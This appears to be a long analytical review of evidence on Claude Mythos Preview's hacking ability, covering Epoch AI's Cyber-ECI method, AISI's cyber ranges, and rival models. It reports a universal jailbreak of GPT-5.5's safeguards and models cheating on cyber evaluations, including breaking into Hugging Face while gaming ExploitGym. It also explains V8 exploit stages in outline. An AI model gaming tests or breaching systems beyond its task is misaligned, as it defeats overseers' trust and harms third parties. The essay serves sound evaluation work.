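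Elze still called the model "legitimately impressive" and said that anyone pretending otherwise was "coping". He thinks faster exploit development strengthens the case for basic security practices, because it makes slow patching riskier. His advice is sound for a hospital or a retailer, which can't repair Windows or Firefox itself. It is less useful to the makers of such software, who have to find the flaws before anyone can install a patch.

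### Who gains from which answer

AISLE profits if customers believe they don't need Anthropic's model. It now sells "Sovereign AI Cybersecurity", which runs inside the customer's own systems, and its *Control Is the New Frontier in Security AI* warns buyers against depending on a service that someone else can switch off. Schneier, who cited AISLE's experiment in both of his April posts, reportedly advises the company, though the evidence is a secondhand account of a LinkedIn page. Neither post mentions a connection. TrustedSec sells security services, and Sacks was advising an administration whose defence department had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk.

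Anthropic has the largest stake, because being ahead attracts customers and investors. *Against credulous AI hype* quotes Wiblin as saying that the company's annualised revenue had grown from $9 billion to $30 billion in about three months by the time it announced the model. Glasswing members received free credits and early access, and Wiblin acknowledged that they might be praising the model to stay on good terms with Anthropic, or keeping quiet because of confidentiality agreements. 80,000 Hours encourages people to work on AI risk, so alarming news about AI suits its mission.

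Because so few sources are disinterested, it matters more whether others can repeat a test. They can't repeat Anthropic's internal comparisons, but Fort published his prompts and the models' full answers. When an outsider reported that one small model also flagged a bug in the patched FreeBSD code, Fort ran that test and published the unflattering results.

The two sides disagree on these questions of fact:

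1. How far ahead of the existing trend was Mythos Preview? Point Estimate's answer was less than a month, and Epoch AI's was about seven.
2. Did GPT-5.5 and other rivals match it, or did the early tests fail to show the difference?
3. How much better is it at exploit development, including against targets with modern protections?
4. Could earlier or cheaper models have found the same bugs without someone showing them where to look?
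5. Did the surge in reported vulnerabilities come from the model, or from the money and effort that arrived with it?
6. Does it produce few enough false positives to save people time?
7. Have attackers or defenders gained more as access to such models has widened?

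## Epoch's answer and the index behind it

Epoch AI's estimate that Mythos Preview was seven months ahead of trend applies only to exploit development. Epoch AI used a different kind of evidence to assess vulnerability discovery, which lacked the good tests available for exploit development.

### Benchmarks for exploits, field reports for discovery

To assess exploit development, Epoch combined scores from about fifteen hacking benchmarks into a single index, the Cyber-ECI, and compared Mythos Preview with the trend among earlier models. It also considered Anthropic's own experiments, in which Mythos Preview often achieved arbitrary code execution (ACE) even with little information about the flaw, while earlier models rarely did. The index and the experiments both pointed to a large advance.

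Discovery was harder to judge because Epoch knew of no benchmark for finding flaws in source code that could still separate the best models. The closest was a private Anthropic test that uses OSS-Fuzz programs, though it also gives credit for exploits. Mythos Preview caused a crash 76.7% of the time on that test, compared with 61.5% for Claude Opus 4.8, which Anthropic released in late May.

Epoch therefore looked at real software. It counted serious CVEs from 21 organisations and found a steep rise that coincided with the model's release. It also read reports from Glasswing members. Mozilla considered the model as good as elite security researchers, though the model hadn't found any new class of bug. Palo Alto Networks said that in under three weeks, frontier models, including OpenAI's, had done a year's worth of penetration testing (authorised attempts to break in). Amazon Web Services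 said Mythos Preview was better than earlier models and had helped strengthen some of the company's best-tested code.

None of these reports shows what an older model would have found with the same money. Some evidence, from AISLE's experiment with small open models and from curl, also suggested that earlier models were already good at finding flaws. The maintainers of curl, a heavily audited tool for transferring data, had reportedly used several AI scanners before Glasswing. Mythos Preview then found one low-severity flaw in curl and reported four false positives.

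Epoch AI called Claude Mythos Preview "much better than GPT-5.5" at exploit development. It thought the model might be comparable to an elite researcher at finding vulnerabilities, but left open how far it surpassed earlier models. Epoch thought the model's advantage in finding them was probably that it produced fewer false positives and better judged which flaws were serious, which could still save people a lot of time. It expected that if such abilities became widely available, software owners would have to patch much faster to avoid a big increase in successful attacks.

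### How different tests end up on one scale

The Cyber-ECI is a version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which Epoch built to track AI progress over longer periods than any single benchmark allows. Most older models would score zero on a benchmark that is hard for today's models, which get nearly full marks on the benchmarks that used to separate the older ones. Models also take different sets of benchmarks, so people often can't compare two models directly.

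*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) sets out the method behind the index. Ho and Denain also co-wrote the Mythos review. Google DeepMind, an Anthropic competitor, funded the paper, and two of its five authors work there, but Epoch AI's *Overview* describes the index as Epoch's independent product and links to its public code.

The method resembles item response theory, which examiners use to compare students who sat different exams. Epoch AI compares it to chess, where both players and puzzles can have ratings. Each AI model gets one number for its capability, and each benchmark gets one number for its difficulty and another for its slope. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula that connects them:

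expected score = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ), where x = α × (C − D)

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, α is its slope, and e is a constant of about 2.718. On a graph, the formula makes an S-curve. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The expected score rises fastest around that point and levels off near 0% and 100%.

The slope controls how steep the middle of the curve is. Epoch AI illustrates this with two benchmarks of equal difficulty, 145.4 points. WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, has a slope of 0.08, and ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, has a slope of 0.21. A model must gain about 35 points to go from 20% to 80% on WeirdML, but only about 13 on ARC-AGI. ARC-AGI is therefore better at separating models close to its difficulty, while WeirdML is useful over a wider range.

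An example with invented numbers shows how the method compares models that have no test in common. Suppose tests A and B both have a slope of 0.1, so a model that scores 73% on either test is 10 points above that test's difficulty.

| Invented model | Score on test A | Score on test B | Capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 73% | 50% | 140 |
| Y | 50% | not taken | 130 |
| Z | not taken | 73% | 150 |

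Model X took both tests. Its capability is 10 points above A's difficulty and equal to B's, so B is 10 points harder than A. If A's difficulty is 130, B's is 140. Model Y scored 50% on A, which puts it at 130, and model Z scored 73% on B, which puts it at 150. Z is therefore 20 points more capable than Y, although the two never took the same test. The formula also predicts that Z would score about 88% on A.

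The comparison requires at least one model, such as X, that has been scored on both tests. With real data, the slopes are also unknown and the scores never fit perfectly. Ho and colleagues therefore had a computer adjust all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together to minimize the sum of the squared differences between the predicted and real scores. They used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. For the general index, Epoch has since replaced this approach with a Bayesian method, which produces a range of plausible values for each capability, difficulty and slope.

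The scale is arbitrary. Epoch sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) at 130 points and GPT-5 (August 2025) at 150, and places everything else relative to them.

To measure skill in one field, Epoch normally keeps the benchmark difficulties and slopes from the general index and recalculates each model's capability using only the tests in that field. That wouldn't work for hacking because the general index contains almost no hacking tests. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* instead fits the hacking and general benchmarks together, then recalculates each model's capability from its hacking scores alone.

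### From points to months

To measure how far ahead of trend a model is, one draws a straight line through the scores of earlier leading models and finds when the line would reach the new model's score. In another invented example, the line rises one point a month and stands at 150 when a model comes out. If the model scores 157, the line would reach that score seven months later, so the model is seven months ahead. If the line rose two points a month, the same score would put the model only three and a half months ahead.

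Epoch AI found that the best scores on its general index had risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when the first reasoning models appeared (models trained to work through a problem before answering). Epoch scales its indexes for single fields to rise at the same overall pace, so seven months of progress is roughly eight points. Eight points would take a model from 50% to about 65% on a benchmark as shallow as WeirdML, where scores rise slowly with the index, and from 50% to about 84% on one as steep as ARC-AGI.

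Epoch scales the Cyber-ECI and its other field indexes to rise at the same pace as the general one, so they can't be used to find out whether hacking ability is growing faster than, say, mathematical ability. According to the documentation, they can still be used to detect a one-off jump, which is what Epoch claims for Mythos Preview. The choice of scale doesn't affect the number of months, because stretching the scale would increase the gap and the slope of the line by the same factor.

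### What went into the Cyber-ECI

Epoch AI listed fifteen benchmarks or benchmark families in its June review. Several came from the British AI Security Institute (AISI), and others came from AI companies, academics and the security firms Irregular and XBOW.

| What the model must do | Benchmarks | Attempts allowed per task, where stated |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieve a flag in a CTF challenge | AISI's four difficulty levels, Cybench, InterCode-CTF, OpenAI's CTF set | One for AISI and Cybench, twelve for OpenAI |
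| Complete an attack on a simulated network | AISI's two cyber ranges, OpenAI's fifteen, Irregular's CyScenarioBench | One for AISI and Irregular, sixteen for OpenAI |
| Build a working exploit | ExploitBench, ExploitGym, CVE-Bench, Anthropic's SCONE-Bench, XBOW's web test | One for the first three, eight for SCONE-Bench |
| Crash a program using a described flaw | CyberGym | One |
| Turn plain instructions into computer commands | NL2Bash | |
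| Write rules that detect attacks | Microsoft's CTI-REALM | |

Most of these tests involve exploits, but some also require the model to find the flaw. SCONE-Bench gives the model the code of 405 smart contracts (programs that hold and move cryptocurrency) without identifying their flaws. OpenAI's version of CVE-Bench provides neither a description of the flaw nor the source code. The Cyber-ECI therefore partly measures skill at finding flaws, even though Epoch used it to judge exploit development. ExploitBench and ExploitGym isolate exploitation better because they specify which flaw to exploit.

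Epoch adjusted some of the scores before combining them. *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) collects 898 real vulnerabilities, and Mythos Preview turned 157 of them (17.5%) into working exploits with standard protections switched off. But some of the tasks are probably impossible, since not every flaw can be exploited. *Brief notes on the OpenAI/Hugging Face incident*, by one of the review's authors, cites from memory an emailed estimate by the benchmark's creators that 60% to 70% of the tasks were solvable.

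Epoch took the middle of that range. It assumed that 65% of the 898 tasks, or 583.7, were solvable, which raised Mythos Preview's score to about 27%. The same adjustment raised GPT-5.5's score, based on 120 successes, from 13.4% to 20.6%. The adjustment has little effect on the comparison between the two models. With the slope held fixed, it widens the gap given by the formula by about a tenth.

The assumption that 65% of the tasks are solvable is an informed guess. Wang and colleagues' models solved 239 different tasks across all their experiments, which establishes only that at least 27% are solvable. It is reassuring, then, that Epoch AI reported similar results for any assumption of 50% or more.

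Epoch set the maximum CyberGym score at 95% because it found that about 5% of the descriptions were too vague to identify the right flaw. It suspected that even 95% was too high and that the best models had essentially saturated the benchmark. For Opus 4.6, it used a later, corrected score of 74% instead of the 67% in Anthropic's April system card, which shrinks Mythos Preview's lead from 16 points to 9.

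XBOW published its results as odds of success, which Epoch converted to percentages (odds of three to one, for example, became 75%). Epoch took some of the AISI scores from published graphs. For ExploitBench, it mostly used the better of a model's results with and without "nudging".

### How certain the seven months are

Epoch gave a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months for Mythos Preview's lead over the trend. It estimated that GPT-5.5, which came out about two weeks later, was 3 months ahead of the trend, with an interval of 1 to 5 months.

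According to its documentation, Epoch AI now calculates intervals for the cyber index by resampling each model's benchmark results. It randomly draws as many results as the model has, allowing repeats, so some count more than once and others not at all, and then recalculates the model's capability. Epoch does this 2,000 times, also varying the benchmarks' difficulties and slopes, and the interval covers the middle 90% of the estimates. A wide interval therefore means that the estimate depends heavily on which benchmarks Epoch includes.

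The review said the index "unambiguously suggests" a big jump in exploit development. This is fair if it means only that Mythos Preview was above the trend, since even the low end of the interval puts the model three months ahead. The size of the jump is much less certain. A lead of three months would put the model about where Epoch's central estimate puts GPT-5.5, while a lead of thirteen would mean it arrived more than a year early.

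The word is too strong for the comparison with GPT-5.5. The two intervals overlap between 3 and 5 months, so both models could have had the same lead, but only if both true leads were well away from their central estimates, in opposite directions. If the errors in the two estimates were independent and roughly normally distributed, there would be about a 90% chance that Mythos Preview's lead was larger. But the errors aren't independent, because both estimates use the same trend line and many of the same tests. The index gives good grounds for thinking that Mythos Preview was ahead of GPT-5.5, but Epoch needs the results of individual benchmarks to support "much better".

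### Where the index could mislead

Much of the jump comes from four sources: ExploitGym, ExploitBench, AISI's cyber ranges and SCONE-Bench. Mythos Preview had essentially saturated Cybench and CyberGym. These newer, harder tests revealed a difference, but they also have a problem.

Ho and colleagues warned that their method probably overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks. Few models have done well on them, so most of the scores come from the flat bottom of the S-curve, which makes it hard to estimate where the middle is. If ExploitGym is easier than the index assumes, the index will overestimate the capability of a model that does well on it. This would inflate the results of both GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview, and could exaggerate their lead over older models.

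SCONE-Bench has the opposite problem. Mythos Preview exploited every contract tested, but the formula never predicts a score of exactly 100%, however capable the model. A perfect score can therefore raise a model's estimated capability but can't set an upper limit on it. Mythos Preview also had eight attempts at each contract, which made a perfect score easier to reach.

The different numbers of attempts matter less than they may seem. A model with a 20% chance of solving a task on each attempt has an 83% chance of solving it at least once in eight independent attempts. But if every model gets eight attempts, the benchmark is easier for all of them, and the index can account for that by assigning it a lower difficulty. Testing models under unequal conditions on the same benchmark would distort the index more.

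ExploitGym has some differences of this kind. Wang and colleagues obtained the Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6 results in collaboration with Anthropic, and only Mythos Preview received an extra file of instructions. Two AI judges normally checked whether an exploit used the intended flaw, but Claude Code alone judged the Anthropic runs. Using a single judge probably made little difference, since Claude Code agreed with human reviewers in 56 of 58 test cases, although it was too generous in the other two. The effect of the extra instructions is harder to estimate, and Wang and colleagues acknowledged that tailored instructions might improve a model's results.

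Epoch AI didn't run any of the fifteen hacking benchmarks itself. It had to rely on scores from AISI, the benchmarks' creators and the AI companies. Epoch says developers may report only their more flattering results, and for its general index it uses its own tests and independent leaderboards to reduce this bias. Three of the hacking benchmarks use scores only from OpenAI's system cards, so they help rank OpenAI's models but don't compare them directly with Claude. The direct comparison depends on a smaller set of tests run on both OpenAI's and Anthropic's models.

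Some missing results would probably have raised Mythos Preview's score. It was the only model that had completed "Cooling Tower", one of AISI's two ranges, and it did so in three out of ten attempts. The index uses the average number of steps completed, which AISI hadn't published for this model, so Epoch left the result out. Epoch also left out Anthropic's latest exploit experiments because they had appeared shortly before the review and nobody knew the highest achievable score.

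The index also depends on what Epoch counts as a separate benchmark. Ho and colleagues pointed out that splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would double its weight in the index. Epoch enters AISI's CTF challenges as four benchmarks, one for each difficulty level. This is more defensible than an arbitrary split because the levels test different ranges of ability, but it gives one organisation's challenges more chances to influence the result.

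The trend line is also short, starting in early 2025, little more than a year before Mythos Preview. AI progress has changed speed before. On the general index, the best reasoning models improved by 14 points a year, compared with 6 for earlier kinds of model. If hacking ability had begun to rise faster in early 2026, any good new model would look like a leap when compared with a straight line through the previous year.

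It is hard to tell an acceleration from noise. When Ho and colleagues tested their method for detecting accelerations on simulated data with steady progress, it falsely detected one 38% of the time on average. That error rate doesn't apply to Epoch's seven-month figure, because Ho and colleagues were looking for a change in the trend's slope, whereas Epoch measured one model's distance from the trend. The result is still a reason not to treat one high point as proof that the trend has changed.

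A single number also doesn't show differences between kinds of skill. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) found that Claude models do better on programming tests than their general scores would suggest. Hacking skills could be similarly uneven. For example, a model might be better at attacking a browser than at moving through a company network. Two models with the same Cyber-ECI may therefore be dangerous in different ways. The index also measures how hard tasks are for AI models, not people, so a score can't show that a model has reached the level of a human expert.

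The index barely covers defence. Its only defensive benchmark is CTI-REALM, in which a model reads reports about attackers and writes rules to detect them, and the review used a score only for the early version of Mythos Preview. No benchmark in the index measures bug discovery alone, so defenders can learn little from the model's seven-month lead about whether it will find more bugs in their own code.

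### Other readings and later versions

A week before Epoch's review, Chris Meserole gave Congress a different assessment. Meserole heads the Frontier Model Forum, an industry-supported nonprofit whose members include Anthropic and OpenAI. In *The AI Security Landscape*, Meserole (2026) said that the latest models' hacking abilities continued a long-standing trend rather than jumping suddenly. He first cited SWE-bench Verified, a test of software engineering. In early 2025, researchers had predicted that the best score would reach 87% by early 2026. The leading models at the start of 2026 scored about 80%, and Mythos Preview scored 93%, which Meserole considered only slightly above the forecast.

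Near the top of a test, though, a few percentage points can represent a large difference in ability. Mythos Preview failed 7% of the tasks, about half the 13% the forecast implied. On Epoch's S-curve, going from 87% to 93% takes a bigger increase in capability than going from 80% to 87%. Also, SWE-bench Verified tests whether a model can fix ordinary software problems, not whether it can build an exploit.

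Meserole also argued that AI systems had been finding unknown flaws in real software since 2024. Google's Big Sleep, for example, had found about 20 by August 2025. This is evidence of steady progress in finding flaws, but Epoch agreed that earlier models were already good at that, so his testimony does little to challenge its conclusion about exploits.

People also disagreed about whether to compare a model with its own company's trend or with the trend across all companies. According to *Claude Mythos #3*, the writer Ramez Naam calculated that Mythos Preview broke the trend in general ability among Anthropic's models, but not among all companies' models. In his view, Claude had moved from well behind OpenAI's models to narrowly ahead. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, questioned whether the analysis was meaningful. Epoch's comparison avoids the problem of whose trend to use because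 it includes several companies, and it concerns hacking rather than general ability.

AISI, which tracks how quickly AI hacking ability doubles, reported that both Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had substantially exceeded its two estimates of the trend, but said it was unclear whether this was the start of a new, faster trend. This is only partly independent support for Epoch's result, because several of AISI's tests are also in the Cyber-ECI.

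Epoch has continued to develop the index, and its documentation now lists 34 hacking benchmarks that it adds to the general set. It has also tightened the rule for including a model, which used to require results on at least two benchmarks in a field and now requires at least two scores between 5% and 95%. This excludes a model whose results are nearly all at the top or bottom of the scale. New tests will remain necessary, because models keep outgrowing the old ones. Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026) reported in July that fixed challenges no longer captured how models such as Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 behave in realistic conditions.

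That month, OpenAI disclosed that its new GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger unreleased model had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, while trying to cheat on ExploitGym. Epoch AI's *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face* (2026) added GPT-5.6 Sol to the Cyber-ECI graph and described both it and Mythos as very large leaps over the earlier trend, but did not give a new estimate of their size in months. With models from two companies now well above the old trend, it is harder to tell an exceptional model from a general speedup in progress.

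## Did rival models match Mythos Preview?

The sceptics' best-known factual argument is that OpenAI's publicly available GPT-5.5 was as good as Mythos Preview, which Anthropic was withholding. The argument rests on tests that the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published on 30 April 2026. The blogger Willison (2026) summed up the result that day, writing that GPT-5.5 was "comparable to Mythos, but unlike Mythos it's generally available right now".

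That was a fair description of the version of Mythos Preview that AISI had tested by then. In May, AISI tested a stronger version, which beat GPT-5.5 on both of AISI's simulated networks, although each model made only ten attempts per network.

### What the tests measure

AISI's harder capture-the-flag (CTF) challenges involve building exploits for memory flaws, breaking weak encryption and working out what disguised malware does. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* put the total at 95 in late April.

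AISI sorts the challenges into four tiers by the experience a person would typically need. Its paper *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes the lowest, "technical non-expert", as suitable for someone like a data analyst, who is comfortable with computers but knows little about security. Apprentice tasks require about one to three years in the field, practitioner tasks three to ten, and expert tasks more than ten.

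AISI also used two cyber ranges. "The Last Ones" simulates a company network of about 20 machines in four separate sections, and its 32 steps would take an expert about 20 hours. The model starts inside the network without passwords and has to find weak machines, steal login details, move from one section to the next and reach a protected database. "Cooling Tower" simulates a seven-step attack on an industrial control system. AISI records how many attempts reach the end and how many steps the model completes on average.

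The AI Security Institute cautioned that nobody defends these networks, and "The Last Ones" contains a route to the database that its builders included deliberately. Comparisons between models are more reliable than the scores themselves because all the models face the same network, but a model gets no credit for stealth.

### The results from April and May

In AISI's April tests, Mythos Preview became the first model to solve "The Last Ones", succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 of the 32 steps on average, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6. It didn't solve "Cooling Tower", but it got stuck among the ordinary office computers rather than the industrial equipment, so the failure is only weak evidence about its skill with industrial systems. On the expert CTF tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025, it succeeded 73% of the time.

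GPT-5.5 then solved "The Last Ones" in 2 of 10 attempts. It also averaged about 22 steps and got stuck in the same part of "Cooling Tower". The Decoder reported that GPT-5.5 scored 71.4% on expert CTFs and Mythos Preview scored 68.6%, a difference within the margin of error. Both were far ahead of the next models, GPT-5.4 at 52.4% and Claude Opus 4.7 at 48.6%.

Anthropic later gave AISI access to a newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May, reported that this checkpoint solved "The Last Ones" in 6 of 10 attempts and "Cooling Tower" in 3 of 10. Epoch AI treats the newer checkpoint as the April version, although AISI's own April post describes the early version.

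| Test | Mythos Preview, early version | GPT-5.5 | Mythos Preview, April version |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The Last Ones", solved | 3 of 10 | 2 of 10 on 30 April, 3 of 10 in May | 6 of 10 |
| "Cooling Tower", solved | 0 | 0 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| Expert CTFs | 73%, later given as 68.6% | 71.4% | not in the May post |

Ten attempts are too few to be conclusive. If two equally good models made ten attempts each and had nine successes between them, a model chosen in advance would get six or more of the nine about 18% of the time. If they had three successes between them, as on "Cooling Tower", that model would get all three about 10% of the time. Both results favor the April version, which makes luck a less likely explanation. They are reasonable evidence that the April version was better at attacking networks, but they don't show by how much.

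### Why 73% became 68.6%

AISI's April post reported that Mythos Preview scored 73% on expert tasks, but three weeks later the figure was 68.6%. Neither the April post nor The Decoder's report explains the change. It affects the comparison with GPT-5.5, because Mythos Preview is ahead on the April figure and behind on the later one.

The newer checkpoint that AISI introduced in May can't be the reason, because it was stronger than the previous one and should have raised the score.

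If AISI reran the test, chance could explain the change. The four expert scores that The Decoder reported exactly match 75, 72, 55 and 51 successes in 105 attempts. AISI gave each model five attempts per task, so there were probably 21 expert tasks. If so, GPT-5.5 beat Mythos Preview by three successes out of 105. Mythos Preview's April score of 73% would be 77 successes, five more than in the later result, and a model's score could easily vary by that much between runs.

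AISI may also have changed the tasks. It does adjust its full set, which had 95 challenges in late April and 96 by July. The expert tier has about 21 tasks, so replacing or correcting one could move a score by almost five points. Under either explanation, the expert CTF results are not a good reason to rank one model above the other.

### GPT-5.5's safeguards

The sceptics' argument also depends on whether people could get past GPT-5.5's safeguards. According to The Decoder, AISI's researchers took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak, a way of prompting the model that made it comply with every malicious cyber request they tried. OpenAI then updated its protections several times, but a configuration problem prevented AISI from checking whether the final version worked. AISI's researchers are specialists, and an ordinary criminal might have taken much longer or failed. Even so, the result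 supports the sceptics' view that determined attackers could already use something close to the early version of Mythos Preview.

### Do Epoch's explanations suffice?

Epoch AI gave two reasons why people had thought the models were equal. Some testers had used the early version of Mythos Preview, which was close to GPT-5.5, and many of the benchmarks used in the comparison were nearly saturated.

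AISI first tested an early version of Mythos Preview, which explains the results on its ranges well. GPT-5.5 was about level with that version but fell behind when AISI tested the newer checkpoint. AISI concluded that a later iteration of the same model can noticeably change its estimates of what AI can do. In early May, the best available evidence supported the claim that GPT-5.5 had matched Mythos Preview, but that evidence was about a weaker model than the one Glasswing members were using.

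Saturation explains less, though it did affect the easier CTF tiers. The leading models had been solving all of the basic tasks since February, and GPT-5.5 scored 99% at practitioner level. Saturation also affected AISI's estimates of "time horizons". A time horizon is the length of task a model can complete with a given reliability, measured by how long the task would take a human expert. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, could do 16-minute tasks 80% of the time. In February AISI had estimated that time horizons were doubling every 4.7 months.

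Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were too good for the method to measure properly. AISI had only six tasks that would take an expert eight hours or more, and the longest took twelve. Mythos Preview solved all six every time, even though AISI limited it to 2.5 million tokens per task to keep results comparable with older models. GPT-5.5 always solved five within the limit, and always solved the sixth once AISI removed the limit. There could be a large difference between the two models that these tasks were too easy to reveal.

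The expert CTFs were not obviously saturated, though, because both models failed about 30% of the time. Epoch pointed out that a benchmark can be saturated below 100% if some tasks are faulty, but gave no evidence that this was true of AISI's expert tier. The use of the early version better explains the tie. This can't be confirmed from the May post, which doesn't give the April version's score on expert CTFs.

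Another, simpler reason for the confusion is that people applied AISI's results to skills the institute hadn't tested. Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026) reported in mid-May that outside testing suggested GPT-5.5-Cyber, OpenAI's version for vetted defenders, was "just as powerful as Mythos at finding bugs and writing exploits". AISI's results alone couldn't support this, since its ranges don't test how well a model searches source code. Benchmarks devoted to exploits showed a wider gap between the two models.

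AISI's later work gives more reasons to be cautious about small differences between models. In July AISI reported cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations, so some recorded successes may not reflect the skill being tested. It also found that raising the limit on computing power changes both a model's measured ability and how fast the best models seem to be improving. On "The Last Ones", AISI stopped each attempt at 100 million tokens, when the best models were still making progress. A higher limit might have widened or closed the gap between Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

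Epoch's explanations therefore show why the reports of a tie don't refute its estimate of a seven-month lead. But AISI's results can't show that Mythos Preview was "much better" than GPT-5.5.

### When OpenAI overtook it

If Mythos Preview was far ahead in April, rivals should have needed some months to catch up. The best public test of this is CyScenarioBench, a set of long attack scenarios built by the security firm Irregular. Epoch confirmed with Irregular that the scores reported by different AI companies are comparable.

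| Model | CyScenarioBench score |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro (Google) | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 16.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | about 25% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 28% |
| Mythos Preview | 29.2% |
| Mythos 5 | 36.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 59% |

GPT-5.6 Sol, new in July, scored about one point below Mythos Preview, a gap that means little on a benchmark with eleven scenarios. But Sol may have been weaker at the hardest work. OpenAI gave it a lot of computing power to attack widely used, well-protected programs, and it produced no working exploit of critical severity for any of them. In *GPT-5.6*, the blogger thezvi concluded from OpenAI's safety report that Sol was a substantial improvement on GPT-5.5 but "still short of Mythos", perhaps a third of the way to Mythos 5.

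OpenAI clearly overtook Mythos Preview in September with GPT-6 Astra. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 59% on CyScenarioBench, about twice Mythos Preview's score. On FrontierCyber, a harder Irregular test that uses real systems, it solved 86 of 226 challenges, compared with 34 for Sol. OpenAI said the model had reached "Critical", the highest cyber risk level in its safety framework, meaning that with the right tools and access, it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

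These dates fit Epoch's estimates. Mythos Preview was seven months ahead of trend in early April, so the old trend would reach its level in early November. GPT-5.5 was three months ahead in late April, so the trend would reach its level in late July. That put OpenAI about three and a half months behind, and it would have caught up in early August if it had kept improving at the old pace. On CyScenarioBench, OpenAI nearly caught up in July and was far ahead by September.

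If Point Estimate was right that Mythos Preview was only about level with GPT-5.5, then Sol, a better model than GPT-5.5, should have passed Mythos Preview in July, but it finished slightly behind. This result slightly favours Epoch's estimate. The evidence is weak because it comes from one small benchmark and companies improve in jumps, when they release a new model. GPT-6 Astra's score also suggests that progress had sped up by September. If so, measuring any lead against the old trend overstates how long rivals needed to close it.

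AISI's own tests are less helpful for working out when OpenAI pulled ahead. In July, a joint assessment by AISI and its American counterpart, UK AISI / CAISI (2026), reported that four models the public can use but not download had solved "The Last Ones". The best two succeeded in 6 and 7 of their 10 attempts, so the April version's result was no longer exceptional. The assessment doesn't name the models, so some of them may have been Anthropic's own.

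By then AISI needed a harder test, so it built "Zero Energy" with advice from the government's National Cyber Security Centre. This range had stronger security controls and no deliberately planted route for an attacker. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported on 1 December that both models had solved it in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol had failed every time. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) reported that GPT-6.2 Astra had succeeded in all 12 of its runs. AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so members of the public couldn't expect the same results.

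AISI hasn't yet reported how any Claude model does on "Zero Energy", and plans to test other companies' models later. Sol was about as good as Mythos Preview on CyScenarioBench, so Mythos Preview might well fail "Zero Energy" too, but this is a guess based on a different benchmark.

### Google and the open-weight models

Google's progress is much harder to date. Epoch's only CyScenarioBench score for a Google model is the zero for Gemini 3 Pro, which is older than Mythos Preview. Google's later models don't appear to have public scores on AISI's ranges either. Google may have overtaken Mythos Preview at some point in 2026, but these tests can't show whether or when it did.

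The evidence is better for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. They matter especially because users can remove their safeguards and the developer can't withdraw them. In AISI's July tests, the strongest open-weight model it had tested, GLM-5.2 from the Chinese company Z.ai, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 on CTF tasks but only matched Opus 4.5, a model from November 2025, on the ranges. These results don't support Tom Uren's claim that open-weight models had caught up with Mythos Preview by late June.

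Another Chinese model, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, came closer to matching Mythos Preview. UK AISI and CAISI found that it solved "The Last Ones" in 1 of 10 attempts and completed 17 steps on average, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2. The early version of Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps, and the best American models of July averaged 28.5. TechInformed reported that Moonshot later released Kimi K3's weights, so anyone with enough computing power can now run it.

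AISI estimated in July that the leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones, down from the six to ten months it had measured through most of 2025. It cautioned that this didn't show whether open-weight models would repeat the jump made by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. Barry's later *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* uses Epoch's Cyber-ECI instead of AISI's ranges. It estimates that GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2, was at the level the best closed models had reached six to seven months earlier. At that lag, an open-weight model as capable as Mythos Preview would be due in about October or November 2026, at least three months after Uren thought one had arrived.

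## How much better is it at building exploits?

AISI's simulated networks test many skills at once, so they can't isolate exploit building, the skill in which Epoch AI thought Mythos Preview had made its large advance. Four other tests come closer. Anthropic built two of them, one from crashes in the Firefox browser and one from contracts that hold cryptocurrency. University researchers led the work on the other two, ExploitBench and ExploitGym, which compare Anthropic's models with other companies' models.

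### From a crash to control

Crashing a program is only an early step towards controlling it. In *ExploitBench*, Lee and Brumley (2026) divide the path from a faulty line of code to full control into a ladder of 16 abilities. They built their test around V8, the engine that runs web page code in Chrome and Edge. Because V8 runs code from any site a user visits, Google has given it several layers of defence. One layer, the V8 sandbox, isolates the memory that holds a page's objects so that a bug in the engine doesn't expose the rest of the process.

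| Stage | Abilities | What the model must show |
|---|---|---|
| Reach the flaw | 2 | Run the faulty function and the faulty lines |
| Trigger it | 3 | Make the vulnerable version misbehave where the repaired one doesn't |
| Build tools inside the sandbox | 4 | Locate an object in memory, pass off chosen data as an object, and read and write inside the fence |
| Get outside the sandbox | 5 | Find three areas of memory that have random addresses, and read and write anywhere in the process |
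| Take control | 2 | Choose which instruction runs next, then run any code |

Suppose a flaw makes the engine treat a number as the address of an object. With most numbers, the engine reads from a meaningless location and the program crashes. With the right number, it reads data that the attacker prepared and treats it as, say, a list of a million entries when there is only room for ten. Asking for the eleventh entry then reveals whatever comes next in memory. This gives the attacker a repeatable way to read memory, which is far more useful than a crash. Security researchers call such a tool a primitive.

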